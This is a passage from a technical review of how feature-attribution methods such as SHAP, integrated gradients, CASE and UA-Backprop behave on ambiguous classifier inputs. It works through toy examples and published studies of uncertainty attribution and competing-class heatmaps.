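The study says in its discussion that disagreement is concentrated near decision boundaries, which would make it directly relevant to ambiguous inputs, but the evidence is indirect. The study averages the rank correlations among four models' explanations of an input and checks whether a fifth model agrees. The fifth model agreed 89.2% of the time when the average was above 0.7, and 34.1% of the time when it was below 0.5. This shows that some inputs have more stable explanations than others, but not that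 the unstable ones lie near a boundary. That is harder to test because the filter keeps only inputs where all five models predict the same class. If each model picked one of two classes independently at random, all five would agree on only one input in sixteen. Models trained on the same data don't predict independently, so a larger share of ambiguous inputs will remain, but probably still a small one.

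The corner bars show how the choice of model could matter in a flat overlap. With unlimited data, a logistic regression learns log-odds of w(x₁ − x₂) for some positive w. At (0.5, 0.5), its interventional SHAP scores are −0.75w and +0.75w, which agree in sign and relative size with those of the exact posterior. At (0.9, 0.1), which is also in the overlap, they are −0.35w and +1.15w. The regression's score for x₂ is then more than three times the size of its score for x₁, while the posterior's scores are still −0.19 and +0.19. The two models disagree because a linear model can't stay flat across the overlap, and the size of the disagreement depends on where the input lies.

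### Moving the input slightly

In *Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition*, Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) studied a different kind of instability, in which the model stays fixed and the input changes slightly. They sampled 30 points within a distance of 0.1 of each test input, divided the change in the SHAP scores by the distance moved, and recorded the largest result. They then correlated this number with three estimates of aleatoric uncertainty on ten tabular datasets, averaging the correlations over 100 runs.

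Higher uncertainty usually went with less robust scores. Of the 30 correlations, 27 were positive, ranging from 0.05 to 0.68. The three negative ones, for the Ionosphere, Sonar and Wine datasets, all came from an estimate based on an input's nearest neighbours. On Wine, this estimate gave a correlation of −0.31, while the other two gave 0.38 and 0.39. When the researchers set aside the 30% of inputs with the highest epistemic uncertainty, the correlation rose from −0.31 to 0.52. So at least one of the estimates probably measured a lack of data as if it were ambiguity, and the size and even the sign of the correlation depend on how one estimates the uncertainty.

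A high value on this measure doesn't necessarily mean anything is wrong with the explanation. With a single feature, the SHAP score is the output minus the average output, so it changes exactly as fast as the output does. In the two-Gaussian example, the posterior is 14 times steeper at the crossing than at x = 2, so by this measure the explanation is 14 times less robust there, even though the model is perfect and there is no sampling noise. The difference disappears if we explain the log-odds instead.

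In a flat overlap, the measure can give the opposite result. For the corner bars, the interventional SHAP scores of the exact posterior are constant throughout the overlap, so a small move changes them only if it crosses an edge. Only about a fifth of the overlap lies within 0.1 of an edge where the scores jump. In the rest, the explanation is perfectly robust, although the label is as ambiguous as it can be.

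### What a prediction near one half can mean

A predicted probability near one half can come from a flat overlap, a crossing or a poor fit, and the comparisons by predicted probability group all three together. With the two Gaussians, about one input in ten has a posterior between 0.4 and 0.6, and all of these lie near the crossing. In the corner bars, a quarter of the inputs have a posterior in that range, and all of them lie in the flat overlap. A narrower range around one half wouldn't separate the crossing from the flat overlap. A poorly fitted model adds inputs whose true label probabilities are far from one half, as in Olson and Wyner's forests, which pulled posteriors of 0.3 and 0.7 toward one half.

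The grouping also misses ambiguous inputs. Suppose a decision tree has leaves of 5 training points in a flat overlap, and its splits don't depend on the labels. About 63% of these leaves will output 0.4 or 0.6, 31% will output 0.2 or 0.8, and 6% will output 0 or 1. Hwang and colleagues' scale would count the last group as certain, although its inputs have the same posterior as the others. Fully grown trees and overconfident neural networks give confident predictions for even more of the ambiguous inputs. Some of the unstable explanations for "confident" predictions may therefore belong to ambiguous inputs.

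The 2025 study by Zhu and colleagues improves on using the predicted probability alone by trying to separate ambiguity from missing data. But estimates of aleatoric uncertainty also measure only how mixed the labels seem. Even a perfect estimate would be the same in a region where the class probabilities stay evenly mixed and at a point where they cross as one class gives way to another.

### A test with known posteriors

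A synthetic population would avoid these problems. It should contain a flat overlap, a crossing and regions where only one class occurs, with the same density of training points in each. Another region with few training points would show the effect of a poor fit. Researchers could then group the inputs by their true posterior and its slope, and keep those where the models predict different classes.

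Researchers should change one thing at a time. To measure sampling noise, they would rerun the explanation on a fixed model. To measure the effect of retraining, they would use exact attributions wherever possible and test a new random seed separately from a new training sample. To compare different kinds of model, they would use the same explanation method, background points and output scale. When studying added points in trees, they should also record the leaf sizes.

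Knowing the posterior also lets us calculate the correct scores for each method, so we can distinguish stability from accuracy. Hwang and colleagues found that summarising the background data by the centres of 100 clusters greatly reduced the variation between runs. But for a decision tree on Give Me Some Credit, the top three features then differed from those found with the full background in 89% of comparisons, compared with 6% when random samples were used instead. The test should assess rankings only where the correct scores clearly differ, and otherwise compare the signs and sizes of the scores.

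It would be especially useful to compare the stability of attributions in the flat overlap with their stability in the regions with only one class and on the crossing. The posterior is constant in both the flat overlap and the one-class regions, so a difference in stability between them would point to the randomness of the labels. The labels are equally random in the flat overlap and on the crossing, so a difference between those two would point to the slope of the posterior.

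## Can an attribution explain the ambiguity itself?

The attributions so far explain a classifier's output for one class. For an ambiguous input, one may instead want to know why the prediction is uncertain, or which features support each competing class. To answer the first question, one can attribute a measure of uncertainty, usually the entropy of the predicted probabilities, to the features. To answer the second, one can explain each class's score separately or explain the difference between two scores, and the two approaches can give very different results.

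### The gradient of the entropy

For two classes, the entropy is H = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p). It is zero when the classifier is certain and 0.693 nats when p is one half. Its gradient is

∇H = log[(1 − p)/p] ∇p.

The logarithm is zero at p = 1/2, so the gradient of the entropy is zero there, however steep the probability is. Where the two Gaussians cross, the probability is steepest, with a slope of 0.5, but the entropy is at its maximum, so its slope is zero. The entropy's slope is −0.39 at x = 0.5 and +0.39 at x = −0.5, so the entropy rises toward the crossing from either side. But at the crossing itself, a feature that separates the classes and a feature that does nothing both get an attribution of zero.

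The second derivatives of the entropy do distinguish a crossing from a flat overlap. At p = 1/2 they form the matrix −4∇p∇pᵀ, which is −1 at the Gaussian crossing and zero in a flat overlap. But this matrix contains only products of the entries of ∇p, so it gives no information beyond the gradient of the probability. Unlike the gradient, it doesn't show which class an increase in the feature would favor.

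With more than two classes, the gradient of the entropy can point to the wrong competitor. Toure and Stephens (2026), in *Not Just How Much, But Where*, give the derivative of the entropy with respect to the probability pₖ of class k as −1 − log pₖ. Suppose classes a and b each have a probability of 0.45 and class c has 0.10. Because the three probabilities always sum to one, the gradient simplifies to

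∇H = log(0.45/0.10) ∇p_c = 1.5 ∇p_c.

A heatmap of this gradient would show what makes class c more likely, but nothing about the tie between a and b, which causes most of the uncertainty.

### Starting from an input that the classifier is sure about

Integrated gradients avoid the problem by following the entropy from a baseline where it is low. In the corner bars, the exact posterior has zero entropy wherever only one class occurs. Explaining the entropy at (0.5, 0.5) gives the scores (0.693, 0) from a baseline in the class 1 part of the horizontal bar, such as (2.5, 0.5), and (0, 0.693) from (0.5, 2.5), where only class 0 occurs. The same features receive credit as when one explains the probability, but both nonzero scores are now positive, so their signs no longer show which class the change favors.

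Perez, Skalski and colleagues (2021), in *Attribution of Predictive Uncertainties in Classification Models*, developed a method that chooses such a baseline automatically. It uses a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses images into short codes and turns codes back into images. The method searches the codes for an image that resembles the input, has the same predicted class and has almost no predictive entropy. It then follows a straight line between that image's code and the input's code, and adds up the changes in entropy across the images along the way. A short straight path between pixels corrects for what the autoencoder failed to reproduce. Because the baseline's entropy is close to zero, the pixel scores sum to nearly the whole entropy of the input.

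Perez and colleagues tested the scores by blurring the pixels rated as contributing most to the uncertainty and measuring what share of the entropy this removed. The table gives the largest share removed up to the 5% point of the blurring curve for handwritten digits and up to the 10% point for two face-photograph tasks. CLUE, one of the methods they compared, finds a similar image with less uncertainty and scores each pixel by how much it changed.

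| Method | Digits | Smiling or not | Bags under the eyes |
|---|---|---|---|
| IG, plain baseline | 0.51 | 0.09 | 0.13 |
| IG, low-entropy baseline | 0.87 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| Path through the autoencoder | 0.87 | 0.39 | 0.23 |
| CLUE | 0.29 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| LIME | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

For the digits, nearly all the improvement over plain IG came from the baseline, but for smiles the path also mattered. The results are averages over held-out images and don't separate evenly balanced predictions from the rest. A drop in entropy shows only that the blurred pixels kept the network's prediction uncertain. If a stroke makes a digit look equally like a 4 and a 9, blurring it may make the network predict a 4 with high confidence, but the original digit is still ambiguous.

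The baseline rule causes a problem at an exact tie, because the predicted class is then arbitrary. In the corner bars, if the classifier broke the tie in favor of class 1, the baseline would be just to the right of the overlap and x₁ would receive all 0.693 nats, whereas x₂ would receive them all if the classifier chose class 0. Running the method once for each tied class would solve this but would require a second search.

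### Shapley values of the uncertainty

We can also measure how much learning each feature changes the uncertainty about the label. Let v(S) be the entropy of the label given only the features in S. In the corner bars at (0.5, 0.5), the entropy is 0.693 when we know neither feature. Knowing either feature alone gives odds of 4 to 1, which lowers the entropy to 0.500, and knowing both raises it back to 0.693. Each feature therefore lowers the entropy by 0.193 if we learn it first and raises it by 0.193 if we learn it second, so both Shapley values are zero.

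The interaction between the features keeps what the average loses. It is

v({1,2}) − v({1}) − v({2}) + v(∅),

which comes to about 0.39 nats here. It is positive because each feature makes the label clearer on its own and together they don't. In the offset squares all four entropies are 0.693, so the interaction is zero. The entropy interaction thus separates conflicting evidence from absent evidence in these two examples.

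A positive entropy interaction doesn't prove that the features favor opposite classes, however. In the earlier example with 100 inputs and two yes-or-no features, either yes alone gives class 1 a probability of 0.75, and two yeses give 0.5. The entropy interaction is again positive, although both features favor class 1 on their own. Comparing it with the same quantities for the probability shows whether the features favor opposite classes.

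| Input | SHAP, probability | Interaction, probability | SHAP, entropy | Interaction, entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corner bars, (0.5, 0.5) | (−0.3, +0.3) | 0 | (0, 0) | 0.39 |
| Offset squares, (1.5, 1.5) | (0, 0) | 0 | (0, 0) | 0 |
| 100 inputs, two yeses | (0, 0) | −0.5 | (0, 0) | 0.26 |

The Shapley values of the entropy are zero in all three cases, so by themselves they would be useless here.

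Standard SHAP software gives a different result when applied to the entropy, because it treats the entropy of the classifier's prediction as the output and averages it over the unknown features. This average measures how unsure we should expect the classifier to be once it has both features. If we know only that x₁ = 0.5 in the corner bars, the input has a 40% chance of lying in the overlap, so the average entropy is 0.4 × 0.693 = 0.277. The entropy of the label given x₁, which measures how unsure we are when we know only x₁, is 0.500.

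With averaged entropies, each feature gets a Shapley value of +0.26 in both the corner bars and the offset squares. These scores correctly show that both features help place the input among the ambiguous ones, but because they are the same in both examples, they don't show whether the evidence conflicts. Anyone who publishes Shapley values of uncertainty should therefore state which of the two entropies they used.

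### Which kind of uncertainty?

An entropy of 0.693 can come from differences between the networks in an ensemble rather than ambiguity in the data. Suppose half of the networks output 0.98 for class 1 and the other half output 0.02. Their average is 0.5, the same as if every network had output 0.5. To tell these cases apart, researchers split the entropy of the average prediction into the average entropy of the individual networks, which they call aleatoric, and the remainder, which they call epistemic. The first ensemble has 0.10 nats of aleatoric and 0.60 nats of epistemic uncertainty, while the one whose networks all output 0.5 has 0.693 and zero.

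Whether the names of these two parts are accurate depends on the networks. Networks that have memorised random labels in a flat overlap can be confident and still disagree about a new input there. The split then counts intrinsic ambiguity as epistemic uncertainty, although more data of the same kind wouldn't make the label predictable.

Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *Gradient-based Uncertainty Attribution for Explainable Bayesian Deep Learning*, attribute either part of the uncertainty to pixels without differentiating the entropy. Their method, UA-Backprop, first divides the uncertainty among the classes. In the aleatoric and total versions, each class gets its own term −pₖ log pₖ. The method then passes these amounts to the logits (the class scores before the softmax) and spreads each logit's amount over the pixels according to a heatmap for that logit. Every step preserves the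 total, and all the pixel scores are positive.

This method avoids the zero gradient at a probability of one half. With two evenly balanced classes, each logit receives 0.347 nats, so the final map is the average of the two classes' heatmaps multiplied by 0.693. But the scores are complete because the heatmaps are rescaled to sum to one, so the method would distribute the full 0.693 nats even in an overlap where no small change to any pixel affects the prediction.

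Wang and colleagues also ran a blurring test on four image datasets, using ensembles of networks. Blurring at most 2% or 5% of the pixels removed 61% of the epistemic uncertainty on average with UA-Backprop, compared with 56% with IG and 39% with CLUE. They left out aleatoric uncertainty because blurring an image is likely to increase it, so the test doesn't measure whether the method finds the sources of intrinsic ambiguity. They do show aleatoric maps for digits, where the high scores tend to lie along the edges of the strokes.

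Toure and Stephens divide epistemic uncertainty among the classes instead of the features. Class k gets Var[pₖ]/(2μₖ), where μₖ and Var[pₖ] are the mean and variance of its probability across repeated predictions with different sampled weights. They split the grades of diabetic eye disease into those that need treatment and those that don't, and used the scores of the grades that need treatment to decide which predictions a doctor should review. This reduced their measure of risk, which is based on missed serious cases, by 34.7% compared with using the total epistemic uncertainty.

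With only two classes, dividing the scores by class adds no information at a tie, because both classes have the same variance and a mean of one half, so their scores are always equal. If every network outputs one half, the scores are zero, which is correct for epistemic uncertainty. The scores are also approximate. In the disagreeing ensemble above, they sum to 0.46 instead of 0.60, and the skewness-based check that Toure and Stephens propose would not detect the error because the two groups of networks are symmetric around one half.

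### One class's score or the difference between two

Many methods start from a class's logit to explain which features support that class. *Hybrid Attribution Priors for Explainable and Robust Model Training* (2025) gives an example of two similar classes of message, requests to set an alarm and questions about an existing alarm. Suppose a simple classifier computes each logit by adding up points for words. "Alarm" adds 3 to the logits of both alarm classes, "set" adds 2 to the first and "check" adds 2 to the second. A third class, for all other messages, has a logit of zero.

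For the message "Check that my alarm is set", both alarm classes have a logit of 5 and a probability of 0.498. The table shows each word's contribution relative to a message that contains none of these words. Because the logits are sums, IG and Shapley values are the same with this baseline.

| Output explained | "alarm" | "set" | "check" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit for setting an alarm | 3 | 2 | 0 |
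| Logit for asking about one | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Difference between the two | 0 | 2 | −2 |

The two separate explanations both give the highest score to "alarm", which doesn't help anyone decide between the two classes. The difference between the explanations shows which words favor one class over the other. A person would read the message as a question, so the tie comes from the classifier's crude rule and the label isn't intrinsically ambiguous. "Alarm at seven" could mean either, and the difference gives each of its words a score of zero because none of them favors one alarm class over the other.

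Lerma and Lucas pointed out that adding the same function to every logit doesn't change any probability. If we subtract 3 from all three logits whenever a message contains "alarm", the word's score drops from 3 to zero for both alarm classes. The differences between classes stay the same, and the word still scores 3 higher for either alarm class than for the third class. The word is therefore evidence for the two alarm classes relative to the third. If there were only two classes, we couldn't tell from the probabilities whether a feature supported both or neither.

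The map from UA-Backprop has the same problem because it averages heatmaps of single logits. If each heatmap is proportional to the absolute contributions in the table, "alarm" gets 60% of the uncertainty before the subtraction and none afterwards, although the subtraction changes neither the classifier's predictions nor its uncertainty.

Explaining the probability of one class only partly solves the problem. When two classes share all the probability, the gradient of either class's probability depends only on the difference between their logits, as the section on gradients showed. If other classes have some probability, the gradient also includes comparisons with them. The difference between the logits of classes a and b, which equals log(p_a/p_b), compares only those two classes, however the probability is distributed.

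### Do heatmaps distinguish the competing classes?

Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025), in *CASE*, tested how much the heatmap for the most likely class differs from the heatmap for the second most likely class. They measured the overlap between the top 5% of pixels in each map. A method passed if the median overlap was significantly below 50%. This is a lenient standard, because two random sets of this size would overlap by about 5%.

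The researchers tested five existing methods from the Grad-CAM family on four networks trained on ImageNet, and the methods passed in 10 of the 20 combinations. Grad-CAM itself passed only with DenseNet, and even that depended on the layer used. When the researchers moved from DenseNet's last convolutional layer to its final normalisation layer, four of the five methods failed.

These results give a good reason not to read two heatmaps as separate evidence for two classes. But the images weren't chosen for being ambiguous. Williamson and colleagues sampled 1,000 validation images for each network and dataset and kept those that the network classified correctly, so the second class may often have had very little probability. Their test measures competition between classes in a network, not disagreement among annotators.

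A large overlap can also be legitimate. If a photograph shows one bird that could belong to either of two species, all the evidence for both is on the bird. A heatmap shows where the evidence is but not what it is, so two correct maps may look alike even if the bill's color suggests one species and its shape suggests the other.

Williamson and colleagues propose a method, also called CASE, that is meant to remove what the classes share. It takes the gradient of the target class's logit and subtracts its projection onto the average gradient of the classes that the network most often confuses with the target. CASE passed the overlap test with all four networks. Removing the pixels that CASE rated highest lowered the network's confidence by about as much as removing those that the other methods rated highest. On ResNet, for example, the drop was 0.141 with CASE and 0.136 with Grad-CAM.

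Subtracting a projection is different from subtracting the other gradient, though, and the result still depends on the arbitrary part that the logits share. If the words in the alarm example are the network's internal features and the question class is the only competitor, CASE's corrected gradient for setting an alarm is (0.92, 2, −1.38) for "alarm", "set" and "check". If we subtract 3 from every logit whenever "alarm" is present, the corrected gradient becomes (0, 2, 0), but the plain difference between the two classes' gradients remains (0, 2, −2). The plain difference is therefore safer when two classes compete.

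### Looking for what two classes share

Sometimes the shared evidence is what one wants to see. *Deliberative Explanations* (Wang and Vasconcelos, 2019) marks image regions that could belong to either of two classes and names the two classes for each region. The method multiplies three heatmaps at every location, one for each of the two classes and one for how difficult the prediction is, so a region stands out only if all three are high.

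They tested the method on photographs of 200 bird species and pictures of indoor and outdoor scenes, using the 100 most difficult test images from each dataset. For the birds, they counted a body part as truly ambiguous between two species if its recorded attributes, such as leg color, were similar in both. About 20% of randomly chosen regions were correct by this standard, and all versions of the method did substantially better.

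For the scenes, the average overlap between the marked regions and objects common to both scene types was 23.8% when a second network, trained jointly with the classifier, estimated the difficulty, and 20.7% when the classifier's own entropy did. The overlap may be lower with entropy because its gradient fades near a tie, as shown above, but the study doesn't test this. Without a difficulty map, the overlap was 23.3%, so the difficulty map made little difference for the scenes.

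Wang and Vasconcelos also showed people a marked region and example pictures from five classes, and asked which two classes the region could belong to. People chose the same two classes as the method 51.9% of the time, compared with 26.3% for random crops of the same size. Random guessing would match 10% of the time. They call this test preliminary, but it is the most direct evidence in any of these studies that an attribution can find ambiguity that people also see.

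The ambiguity in this test is in a part of the input. A white belly may fit two species of gull while the whole bird clearly belongs to one of them. Similarly, deleting x₂ from the records in the first section made an unambiguous label ambiguous. A marked region therefore shows where two classes look alike, but the label of the whole image may still be certain.

The class heatmaps explain softmax probabilities, so if two classes share all the probability, anything that raises one lowers the other by the same amount, and no feature can have a positive gradient for both. In "Alarm at seven", the third class still has a probability of 0.024, so "alarm" has a small positive gradient of 0.04 for both alarm classes. In "Check that my alarm is set", the third class has a probability of only 0.003, and the gradient shrinks to 0.005. The closer the two classes' combined probability is to 1, the harder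 it is to find what they share from these gradients. Comparing each class with a third one on the logit scale would avoid this.

Wang and Vasconcelos later developed SCOUT for the opposite task. It highlights regions that are informative for the predicted class but not for a chosen alternative, then combines this map with the one for the reversed pair of classes. *A Generalized Explanation Framework for Visualization of Deep Learning Model Predictions* (Wang and Vasconcelos, 2023) brings both kinds of explanation together. Using both makes sense for an input with two plausible labels, since one map can show why the choice is between these two classes and the other can show what would favor each.

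### Similar intents in bank messages

*Hybrid Attribution Priors* found the same problem in text from Banking77, a set of 13,083 messages from bank customers in 77 categories of request. The researchers used LIME and SHAP to score how much each word contributed to a large language model's probability for the correct label. The two methods' scores had a correlation of 0.8, so their agreement is weak evidence that either is right about what separates the classes.

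They then listed the words with the highest LIME scores for each category. Many categories had distinctive words, but some shared much of their lists. Among the 15 categories with the most errors, a smaller model trained in the usual way made most of its mistakes between categories whose lists overlapped heavily. This fits the alarm example, where a word that separates two classes from the other 75 gets a high score for both, even if it doesn't help choose between them.

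The researchers worried that training a model to focus on such words would make the confusion worse, so they designed a method that lists the possible categories in the language model's prompt so that the scores reflect the alternatives. With five training examples per category, the small model's accuracy rose from 74.0% without guidance to 78.5% with guidance from LIME and 78.8% with guidance from the new method. The shared words therefore did no overall harm, and considering the alternatives helped very little on average. With the full training set, accuracy was 92.6% without guidance, 92.8% with LIME and 93.4% with the new method.

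None of this shows that individual messages are ambiguous. The analysis uses one correct label for each message and includes no votes from multiple annotators. The categories overlap, but a single word such as "check" may determine a particular message's label.

### Brain scans that doctors score differently

*Beyond Performance Metrics* (Schmid, Ospel and colleagues, 2026) studies a case where experts are known to disagree. The Fazekas score rates bright spots in the brain's white matter from 0 (none) to 3 (severe). In earlier studies, agreement between doctors had a Cohen's kappa of roughly 0.34 to 0.42, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Schmid and colleagues trained networks on scans from 424 people, using four loss functions, and computed heatmaps of the evidence for the predicted score.

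The heatmaps were much the same for all four loss functions, with most of the relevance on the bright spots. But on the data split with the best result, the networks' Matthews correlation with the reference scores ranged from 0.19 to 0.70, where 0 means no better than chance. The heatmaps couldn't explain this difference, because every network seemed to rely on the right regions. The hard part is judging whether what is there deserves a score of 1 or 2.

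The researchers learned more by combining each network's epistemic uncertainty with a map of how it grouped the scans. They picked 12 scans for a second radiologist to score.

| Scans | Number whose score changed | Average change in points |
|---|---|---|
| Confident prediction, different from the label | 4 of 4 | 1.75 |
| Uncertain prediction, near a class boundary | 2 of 4 | 0.75 |
| Confident prediction, same as the label | 1 of 4 | 0.25 |

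The largest changes were where the network's prediction was confident but differed from the label, though twelve scans are too few for firm conclusions. Someone who looked for disputed labels only among the uncertain predictions would have missed these cases.

The scores here are ambiguous because the severity of the spots varies continuously, which puts some scans close to the border between two scores, and because doctors may draw that border in different places. Suppose one doctor gives a 2 when the spots exceed 10 millilitres and another when they exceed 12. If each labels a random half of the scans, their disagreement creates a flat overlap, where any scan with 10 to 12 millilitres has an even chance of either score.

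Recording who scored each scan would remove this overlap completely, as adding x₂ did in the first section. Without that record, no pixel attribution can identify the cause, because the doctor's threshold isn't in the image. In the study by Schmid and colleagues, one radiologist assigned the original scores, so we can't tell from the data how much of the ambiguity comes from borderline scans and how much from differences between doctors. Explaining the log-ratio of two neighboring scores, instead of the predicted score alone, could still show which spots push a scan toward the higher score. Several doctors would have to score the same scans to show whether they agree.
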